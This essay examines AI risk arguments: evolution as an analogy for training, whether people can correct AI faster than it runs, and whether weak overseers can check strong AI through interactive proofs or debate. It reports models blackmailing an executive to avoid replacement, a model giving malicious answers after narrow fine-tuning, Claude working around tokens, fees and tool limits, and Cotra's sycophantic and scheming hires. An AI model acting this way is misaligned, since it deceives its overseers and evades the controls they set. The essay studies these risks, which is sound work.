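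Mowshowitz also thought the two routes to faster progress that Pope allowed were very similar to culture. He compared AIs improving the training of other AIs to people working out how to teach their children. He was not reassured by the possibility that behaviour depends on the details of each new round of training, because developers keep changing those details.

His main objection was about evidence. If civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, and people consciously tried to spread their genes, we would surely be less worried about AI, so our actual history should make us more worried.

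Pope answered with probabilities. Let *G* be the idea that some general feature of learning systems makes them take sharp left turns, and suppose we give it a probability of 30% before looking at human history. If *G* is true, humans were almost certain to take such a turn. The important number is how likely the turn was if *G* is false. If it was only 1%, the probability of *G* after seeing human history is

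0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 98%

Pope thinks it was close to certain, because culture alone explains the turn. At 90%, the result is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 32%

and the evidence has barely changed anything. He regarded Mowshowitz's alternative history as almost impossible. It would be strong evidence if it had happened, but since nobody should have expected it in either case, its absence is weak evidence.

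Mowshowitz is right that this is at least slight evidence, and Pope is right about what determines its strength. The disagreement then depends on whether culture explains the human case, and the researcher Jan Kulveit challenged Pope on that point.

Kulveit objected that animals do not lose everything at death. Parents teach their young, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which Kulveit took as a sign that animals have long had a powerful way to imitate each other. He asked why animals had not already gained more from passing on knowledge if there was so much to gain.

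He suggested that culture may instead be a second evolutionary search, in which ideas compete and spread from brain to brain. He imagined a world where an ape that repeats a particular 128-bit string can cast a spell and becomes 50% fitter. The apes could have been able to pass on the string for a long time, but nothing would happen until one of them stumbled on it. We don't know whether our history was like that, so he thinks we can't rule out a similar jump in AI.

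One answer to his question is that small improvements in passing on knowledge matter little until the loss is nearly gone. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a share *c* of everything it knows. The stock then levels off at

1 / (1 − *c*)

units. Animals that pass on half end up with 2 units. A species that passes on 90% has 10, and one that passes on 99% has 100. Animals could therefore have had real channels of the kind Kulveit describes and still have been missing nearly all of the benefit.

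The formula also supports part of Kulveit's case. If a modest improvement in keeping knowledge can produce a tenfold gain, AI's potential for a similar gain depends on how much of its learning it still loses. Kulveit observed that a person can explain something new to GPT-4, open a new chat window, and find that it has forgotten. Pope's comparison omits this loss because it counts only training. In October 2025 Google reported that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about 36 times the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba had trained its Qwen3 models, which were among the leading models that year. Most of the text Google processes is routine, and developers train on some of what their models write. Even so, the unused learning is probably larger than the quarter calculated above for fivefold growth, though far smaller than what human culture had to draw on.

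### Does selection have a goal to miss?

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, denied that people have drifted away from what selection rewards, which Pope and Mowshowitz both assumed. There are about 8 billion humans and between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees, so measured by copies of its genes, our species has done tens of thousands of times better than its closest relatives. Cannell considered contraception a minor detail by comparison, and warned against defining success in a way that excludes the species "on top a giant heap of utility".

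Critics replied that some insects outnumber us, and that fertility in most rich countries is too low to sustain the population. They also pointed out that people have known about natural selection for more than a century, yet almost nobody tries to make as many copies of their own genes as possible.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people who cared more about reproducing might not have a larger population. A hunter-gatherer who wanted nothing except children might never have invented farming or vaccines. The population may later collapse so far that our genes would have done better if people had remained hunter-gatherers, but this is far from certain. Perhaps 5 million people were alive just before farming began. If every generation from now on were half the size of the last, the population would take almost eleven generations to fall back to that number.

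Another objection is that natural selection has no goal, so people can't have gone against one. Natural selection is a name for the fact that some genes leave more copies than others, and biologists usually count the success of genes, not species.

The argument about goals survives this objection if we state it without attributing wishes to natural selection. Selection kept whatever left more descendants, and it produced minds that want other things. Training similarly keeps whatever scores well. Cannell's objection is harder to avoid because it concerns results. For 300,000 years people have wanted things other than leaving more descendants, and for nearly all of that time they have produced more and more copies of their genes. The makers of an AI might accept its having other goals if it produced the results they wanted and they could be sure it would continue to do so.

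### Breeding an AI or bringing one up

AI developers have foresight, which natural selection lacks, so *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training to animal breeding, where a breeder chooses the trait to select for and checks each generation. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut allowed only the tamest silver foxes to breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups whimpered for human attention and licked people's hands like dogs, and by the twentieth, 35% did. The breeders started with foxes from fur farms, which were already tamer than wild foxes.

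In 2022, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, imagined careful people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction). He thought this would plausibly keep working until the humans were far more capable than people are today. The foxes are some evidence that breeding can change what an animal wants, but not that it would keep working at that level of ability, because the foxes were never smarter than their breeders.

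*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a difference between selection and training to reach the opposite conclusion from Pope and Barnett. Selection can only change a small genome, which then has to produce a whole brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if every letter concerned the brain, there would be about 16,000 connections for each bit.

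The supplement argues that such a tight limit favours simple solutions. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. The simplest way to look like a good friend is to be one, because complete instructions for lying would not fit in the genes. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, so it has room for those instructions. Barnett and colleagues treat this direct control as an advantage for developers. Both effects could be real. A developer can correct more details than selection can, but only details that show up in behaviour the developer can score.

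The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), preferred to leave evolution out and compare training with learning in a lifetime:

| Human | AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that sets up and runs the training |
| Learning from birth onwards | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |
| Natural selection | The engineers who write the code |

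Byrnes's main reason was that engineers don't usually copy evolution's method even when they copy its results. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, but did not breed thousands of generations of aircraft. Likewise, people had designed every successful learning algorithm, apart from a few settings that they left to an automatic search. Byrnes argued that automatic search works best for things that are complicated but quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks, whereas a learning algorithm has fairly simple principles but a single test can take a supercomputer weeks. AI now does part of the research on new algorithms, but it reads, codes and tests as engineers do, so this still looks more like design than selection.

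The change of analogy answers the worst version of the argument about pace, in which training happens to produce an alien mind that learns a billion times faster than the training itself, but it doesn't make Byrnes an optimist. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he points out that our genome, the equivalent of the code, has hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them bigger brains or new training data. They did it by repeatedly generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit.

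In January 2025 Byrnes thought AI models could not do this to any significant degree by themselves, and that the sharp left turn would come when they could. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents have since come closer, although this is easiest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Nobody has shown agents doing the same in economics or philosophy, where they would have to judge for themselves which ideas were good.

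Byrnes also set out the optimists' best argument, which he credits to Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Having a preference about something is generally easier than knowing how to do it. Most people could not make a deadly virus, but they firmly oppose anyone making one. If an AI learns what people want, it can apply that knowledge to things nobody yet knows how to do, so its good behaviour might extend further than its abilities.

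Byrnes doubted that the preference would stay the same while the AI kept changing its ideas and options. He compared this to how a person's values change over decades. People used to climb hills for a beautiful view, and many now get the same satisfaction from playing Zelda. A reader objected that developers give their models a far more detailed account of what they want than people got from their genes. Byrnes replied that today's models can't settle the argument, because it is about what happens after a transition that hasn't occurred.

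### How far trained values carry over

Experiments can still test part of the argument about goals: whether training in one setting produces the intended behaviour in another. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 leading models in a simulated company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Their developers had trained them to be harmless, but that training did not carry over reliably to this scenario.

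Training can also generalize too broadly. In the same year, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious or alarming answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the requests in the training examples said the code was for a computer security class. Since the code was the same, the model seems to have generalized from the apparent reason for writing it.

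Kutasov and colleagues used reasons to train older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. They trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Models also improved when trained on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits.

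This last result resembles the effect of natural selection, which rewarded our ancestors in particular situations and left them with desires suited to those situations. In early 2025, a reader of Byrnes's review had expected something like this, arguing that values based on concepts should carry over further than values based on simple sensations. Genes have little room for anything except the simple kind. Developers can explain to a model in plain language what they want and why, which selection could not do.

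But explaining is not a complete solution. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This weakens any confident claim that good behaviour will extend to new situations by itself. It is weaker evidence against Pope's list of 88 pairs, which was about whether a method that works on one model will work on the next.

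These experiments don't test the argument about pace, because each model was about as capable after the extra training as before. For the same reason, they test only part of the sharp left turn, in which a sudden jump in ability causes values to fail. They do show that a developer who finds a failure can change the training and test the model again, whereas the gene variant for wanting more children would need 72 generations to reach half the population.

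## Can people correct a process that runs faster than they can react?

Developers can retrain a misbehaving model in weeks, far sooner than natural selection could correct anything, but they first have to find out that it is misbehaving. Wiener built much of his 1960 argument on that delay. He accepted that people can in theory criticise whatever a machine does, but argued that the criticism may come long after it could have helped. He gave the example of a car that may hit a wall before the driver can react and stop it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one second to react travels 28 metres before braking.

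A working brake is also useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared the owners of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his body. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, and his master returns just in time to save him from drowning. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop it, he might have drowned before finding it. His last example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt over unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

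The broom and the factory are not clever. Wiener wrote that a machine may outrun its owners without being more intelligent than they are in any way, so his argument depends only on a difference in speed. He thought the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

Anthropic's trial of Claude as manager of an office vending machine was a small version of the bottle factory. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and that the machine had lost money by the end of the month.

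### How long a delay is too long

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering and stabilising things, has an exact version of Wiener's point. What follows is a textbook illustration, not a model of any AI system. Suppose that an error grows by itself at a rate *a*. Someone corrects it in proportion to its size, but each correction takes effect only after a feedback delay of *d* minutes. Then

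change in error per minute = *a* × (error now) − *k* × (error *d* minutes ago)

where *k* is the strength of the correction. It has to be larger than *a*, or the error outgrows it. But a correction based on an old measurement continues for *d* minutes after the error has gone, so a strong one overshoots. People do this in a shower with a long pipe, when they keep turning the tap towards hot and then scald themselves.

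So *k* has an upper limit too. Exactly at that limit, the error swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. If *w* is the frequency of the swing, in radians per minute, the equation requires

*a* = *k* cos(*wd*) and *w* = *k* sin(*wd*)

and dividing the second by the first gives

tan(*wd*) / (*wd*) = 1 / (*ad*)

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is always larger than the angle itself in radians. The left side is therefore greater than 1, and the equation has a solution only if *a* × *d* is less than 1. As the product approaches 1, the upper limit on *k* comes down to meet the lower one, and after that no strength of correction works. For an error that grows by about 10% a minute, the limits are:

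| Delay | *a* × *d* | Corrections that hold the error, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.1 | Between 10% and 151% of the measured error |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | Between 10% and 25% |
| 9 minutes | 0.9 | Between 10% and 12% |
| 12 minutes | 1.2 | None |

Balancing a stick on a fingertip has the same kind of limit, though the equation is slightly different. The tilt of a 1.2-metre broomstick grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in 0.29 seconds. People need about 0.2 seconds to react, and most can learn to balance the broomstick. A pencil falls because its tilt grows by the same factor in 0.11 seconds.

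A speed gap multiplies *a* but doesn't change the human delay. Suppose a team's mistakes compound at 1% a day, and the manager takes a week to notice and correct them. The product of the daily rate and the delay in days is 0.07, which is easy to manage. If the team works 50 times as fast, its mistakes compound at 50% a day and the product is 3.5. The manager would have to respond in less than two days, however good the corrections were.

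The condition is strict because it applies to steering, which is harder than stopping. If people can notice an error at one size and survive it at 100 times that size, they can still stop it after a delay of up to ln(100) / *a*, or 4.6 / *a*. The manager who is a week late could therefore still shut the fast team down in time. A controller given the exact growth rate could also steer despite a longer delay than the condition allows, by calculating the present error from the old measurement. But any unpredicted error would grow unchecked for the whole delay, by a factor of 33 when the growth rate times the delay is 3.5.

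### Why people can run a reactor

People do manage some processes that are much faster than they are. In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and the power is steady if each neutron leads on average to exactly one more. Suppose the operators pull the control rods out slightly too far and each neutron leads to 1.001. In a common type of reactor a generation of neutrons lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the power would grow at a rate of

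0.001 × 10,000 = 10 per second

or by a factor of *e* every tenth of a second. For operators who take five seconds to react, *a* × *d* would be 50.

What saves them is that about 0.65% of the neutrons come late. They come from fragments of split nuclei, which release them after about 13 seconds on average. The growth rate then works out like this:

1. Of the 1.001 neutrons that each neutron leads to, 0.0065 are late and 0.9945 are prompt, meaning that they appear at once. A chain of prompt neutrons alone therefore shrinks by 0.55% a generation and dies out.
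2. Before it dies out, a chain that began with one neutron has contained 1 / 0.0055 ≈ 182 of them.
3. Those 182 lead to 182 × 0.0065 ≈ 1.18 late neutrons.
4. So each late neutron gives rise to 1.18 more about 13 seconds later, and the power grows at 0.18 / 13 ≈ 0.014 per second, or by a factor of *e* in about 70 seconds.

A fuller calculation, with six groups of late neutrons instead of one average, gives about 55 seconds, which brings *a* × *d* below 0.1 for the same operators.

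This works only while the excess stays below 0.65%. Above that, the prompt neutrons sustain the chain reaction by themselves, and at 0.75% the power again grows by a factor of *e* every tenth of a second.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superhuman AI to running a nuclear reactor, because a chain reaction is too fast for people to react to, feeds on itself and leaves little room for error. They use Chernobyl as a warning. During a test there in 1986, operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods and switched off several safety systems. When they pressed the emergency button, the graphite tips of the returning rods briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully, but within a few seconds the power had risen to about 100 times the reactor's rated maximum.

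The comparison works well for speed, and it also shows how much the reactor's designers knew. Physicists had discovered the late neutrons in 1939, three years before anyone started a chain reaction, and could measure how close a reactor was to the dangerous margin. Nobody can measure an equivalent margin for AI. The closest substitute is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration.

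### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes fell several per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss, all in about half an hour. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the findings of the two federal regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. An investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index, at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

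That rule contained a feedback loop, because any increase in trading made the program sell faster. The regulators found that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, had begun passing the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than before. The selling program counted all of these trades as volume.

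FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes. Duffy (2010), who ran the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second near the end. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. According to FOW, the selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and prices stabilised. The pause was about ten times as long as the half-second drop, though it hardly gave a person enough time to read a screen.

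None of the trading programs was cleverer than the people who owned them. The study *The Flash Crash* used the exchange's records to show that high-frequency traders did not cause the fall, and that they traded that day much as they had on the three days before. This makes the crash one of the clearest real examples of Wiener's argument, because a simple program followed its owner's instructions and the damage came too fast for anyone to step in.

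The pause applied only to the futures, so individual shares kept falling. A few sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. CME Group (2010), the company Duffy ran, urged regulators to require similar pauses in every market. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts for shares in large companies that moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, price limits that move with the market have replaced those halts, and for most of the trading day, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%.

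Regulators took 147 days to explain the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their findings to September 30. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the findings contained no specific recommendations for preventing another crash.

### More than anyone can read

The volume of AI agents' work is as much of a problem as its speed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. The usual safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts, but users soon stop paying attention to what they are approving, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

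*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent do anything without asking, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. At 20 seconds each, 300 prompts take an hour and forty minutes. In 31 cases, the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could not have given informed approval.

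AI companies acknowledge the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately. The companies also face the problem in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If each line still takes as long to check, checking all of it takes eight times as many hours.

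*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what reviewers need for their approval to be meaningful: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene, and a way to change the outcome. Wiener's patient lacked evidence, and the boy had no way to stop the broom.

How soon evidence arrives depends on the kind of work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that software suits agents because programs can check it and errors surface quickly. In long-term planning there is nothing to check a plan against, and early errors compound with every step. In the delay condition, planning therefore has a larger *a* and a longer *d* than software development does.

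The delay before a correction can be long even when the mistake is simple. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test on July 18 in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police first heard of this when Anthropic told them on October 7. They found that the tip had gone to spam and had never reached a detective. The model's speed hardly mattered, since a person could have filled in the form almost as quickly. The delay came from not knowing for 81 days that there was anything to correct.

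Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts to check whether the company's models had broken into any other real systems during tests. A person who read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 4,000 years to read them all.

### Safeguards that people set in advance

One answer to Wiener is that nobody has to react in time if the response is already built in, like the exchange's five-second pause. Some reactors have a similar safeguard in their fuel. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately take them past the point where prompt neutrons alone sustain the chain reaction. The power rises to hundreds of times its usual level, but the fuel weakens the reaction as it heats, ending the pulse within a few hundredths of a second.

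The equivalent for AI agents is to limit what they can do without permission. Microsoft has proposed that agents ask people only about uncertain or high-impact actions. If that is one action in a hundred, a user would see three prompts instead of 300 and might read them.

People still have to decide beforehand what a safeguard should measure and where to set its limit, and they have to leave it switched on. The operators at Chernobyl switched safeguards off, and the emergency system that remained was badly designed. Good safeguards can also interfere with each other. On August 24, 2015, rules introduced after the flash crash halted trading almost 1,300 times. Many of the halts were in funds whose value traders could no longer work out from the underlying shares.

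Agents pose a further difficulty because, unlike neutrons, they may look for another route when a safeguard blocks them. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributed most of its models' unintended actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude got past a token or a fee to reach data, and others in which it used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. The company rated the real-world impact as minimal, but these were fixed limits of the kind this reply depends on, and ordinary models got round them while trying to finish ordinary tasks.

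### Watching at machine speed

People could use a fast AI to watch other AIs and correct them with less delay, instead of relying on limits set long in advance. Fast automatic correction works well in some aircraft. The X-29, an experimental jet that first flew in 1984, was too unstable for a pilot to hold steady by hand. Its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second while the pilot decided where to go.

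Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in a similar way. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%. A person working full time and reading one a minute would need about 77 years to finish these, so Claude reviewed them. It found the four break-ins that the company already knew about and no others as serious.

But an earlier search that also relied on AI had missed some transcripts, including those of the fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while collecting material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Although the search was fast, the correction came about seven months late because the search had not covered the right transcripts.

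Reacting as fast as a process runs doesn't guarantee that it stays stable. In the flash crash of May 2010, trading programs that could react within milliseconds passed contracts around faster and faster, because their owners had built them to make money, not to hold the price steady. The X-29's engineers knew what steady flight was and could measure how the aircraft responded. But someone who sets an AI to watch other AIs has to define misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody has seen yet. The watching AI also has to be able to recognise that misbehaviour, and speed alone doesn't give it that ability.

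People also have to correct the monitoring system when it goes wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same with AI agents. They add that approvals people give without thinking may end up in the training data for later models.

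### Slowing the process itself

The remaining option is to reduce *a*. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Amodei's reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

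The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei announced Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends an industry-wide rule of 60 to 90 days. Also in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that makes problems grow twice as fast, people have half as long to correct them.

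The waiting period adds a slow step to a fast loop, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. But the reactor has to wait for those neutrons because prompt neutrons alone can't sustain its chain reaction, whereas a company's researchers keep working during the waiting period with the models they already have.

This is probably why the expected effects are small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates them using the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay, which leaves other research running, would postpone dangerous abilities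 by only two or three days. Lifland stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the plan is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude are needed once AI can improve itself, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compared Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison, and that the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

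Häggström uses a car to make the same point as Wiener. With one second to react and firm braking, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour, 63 from 85 and 28 from 50. Slowing to 50 lets a driver stop in time if they can see 40 metres ahead, but not if they can see only 10. The dispute is therefore largely about how far ahead developers can see. Amodei thinks today's models already show a great deal about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects it would take many years to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

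Amodei calls a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He also considers six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Vinge's argument about competition also applies here.

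Slowing down requires more of people than the other two replies do. Rivals have to agree to it and be able to check on each other, which is why Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company. People also have to use the time they gain. The Straits Times reports that the six-week delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, but legislatures need much longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, three years after it was proposed, and its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

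## Can a weaker mind check the work of a stronger one?

Slowing AI down gives people more time to check its work, but more time doesn't much help someone who can't tell good work from bad. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks readers to imagine that they are eight years old and have inherited a trillion-dollar company. They have to hire an adult to run the company, invest the fortune and make parental decisions, such as choosing their school. They have no trusted adult to advise them and can't see résumés or talk to former employers, and the money attracts all sorts of applicants.

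Cotra describes three types of applicant. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants do whatever makes the child happy for now, or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company's wealth and power for plans of their own. The child can choose between them in several ways:

- Ask each applicant to explain their strategy, and hire the one who makes the most sense. But an eight-year-old can't tell a good strategy from one that sounds good.
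- Show the applicants how a child would decide things, and hire the one who decides most similarly. But a company run the way an eight-year-old would run it will probably fail.
- Give each applicant a trial period, and hire the one who gets the best results. But a Sycophant will produce results that look good to a child, and a Schemer will behave well until the trial is over.

The child stands for AI developers, and hiring stands for training. Like the child, developers judge mostly by behaviour.

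A judge who can't tell good work from work that looks good will reward the second. Suppose a third of the applicants belong to each type. Saints sometimes insist on a trip to the dentist, so only 60% of them pass the child's test, while 90% of the others do. The share of Saints among those who pass is then

60 / (60 + 90 + 90) = 25%

and the child would have done better to draw lots.

The child's problem is a quality gap. An extra month to think over the applicants' strategies would not make them much easier to understand.

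The analogy makes a stronger case for Sycophants than for Schemers. A flawed test is enough to produce a Sycophant, as in Cotra's example of a financial adviser model that earns approval for high returns and learns to put its customers into Ponzi schemes. A Schemer also needs a goal of its own, and Cotra reports that optimists doubt whether trained models will have long-term goals. Holden Karnofsky retells the story in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, but rejects the conclusion that people are doomed if advanced AI arrives before they have worked out how to align it.

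### A job the child can check

The child would not have this difficulty with some other jobs. Suppose the company needs the two prime numbers whose product is 54,173,879. Someone working by hand would have to try almost 900 primes. But if an applicant says the answer is 6,841 and 7,919, any child who knows long multiplication can check it in a few minutes, even if the applicant is a Schemer and far cleverer than the child.

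Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), from a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives a harder example: finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. To check a proposed group, a computer only has to look up

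300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850

pairs of people, which takes it a fraction of a second.

The general question, which computer scientists call P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. If it can, checkers have much less of an advantage than these examples suggest. Hardly any experts think it can. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that P and NP differ at 96%.

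This kind of checking can confirm that a group of 300 friends exists, because an applicant can list its members, but nobody knows a similarly short proof that no such group exists.

### Catching a lie with random questions

A weak checker can sometimes verify more by asking questions. Suppose a man tells a colour-blind woman that one of two balls is red and the other green, but they look the same to her. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. If he can't see a difference, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty right answers can therefore convince her that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference.

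In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover whose power is unlimited and who may be lying. This approach can check enormous calculations. In a small example, the prover claims that the values of 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*, when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, add up to 10. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the correct total is 9.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, written as a formula in *x*. The true answer is 7*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 8 for the two values of *x*. That adds up to 9, so the prover has to send something false, such as 8*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 9.
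2. The verifier picks a random whole number for *x* from 1 to 1,000, say 20. By the prover's formula, the sum there is 161.
3. The verifier sets *x* to 20 and asks for the original formula in terms of *y*. The true answer is 61*y* + 40, and its values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to 141. To reach 161, the prover has to lie again, perhaps with 61*y* + 50.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 35, and works out the original formula once. It gives 2,175, but the prover's formula gives 2,185, so the verifier has caught the lie.

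This works because the true and false formulas are different straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. The prover gets away with a lie only if the verifier picks the crossing point, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 1,000 per round. In this small example, the verifier could have added the four numbers itself. With 100 unknowns, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> values to add, but the questioning would take only 100 rounds.

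In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, showed that interactive proofs can settle every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. This result is known as IP = PSPACE. For such questions, a weak mind can in principle check a much stronger mind's answers without trusting it.

### Two AIs and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The child in Cotra's story never asks the applicants to criticise one another in this way. The paper treated the judge as a computer with limited time and compared three arrangements. A judge working alone can answer the easy questions of the class P. A judge who checks evidence supplied by an AI can answer questions in NP, which includes the problem of the 300 friends. If the judge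 follows a long debate in which both sides play perfectly, the range widens to PSPACE.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. Suppose one AI claims there is one more than that, and the other disputes it. The first AI then has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these must be wrong, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total. The second AI points to a wrong count, and the first has to split that half of the range in the same way. After 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

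Few real disputes end in a question as easy as that. An argument over a new factory might come down to whether a forecast of demand is reasonable, which is no easier for the eight-year-old to judge than the original plan. The mathematics also depends on the verifier knowing exactly how each step works. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes a proof by Adam Bouland and colleagues about computations that can consult a black box, which gives answers without showing how it reached them. With some black boxes, a quantum computer can solve problems whose answers a limited verifier can't check by questioning any prover. Human judgement about whether a plan is wise seems closer to a black box than to a formula in *x* and *y*.

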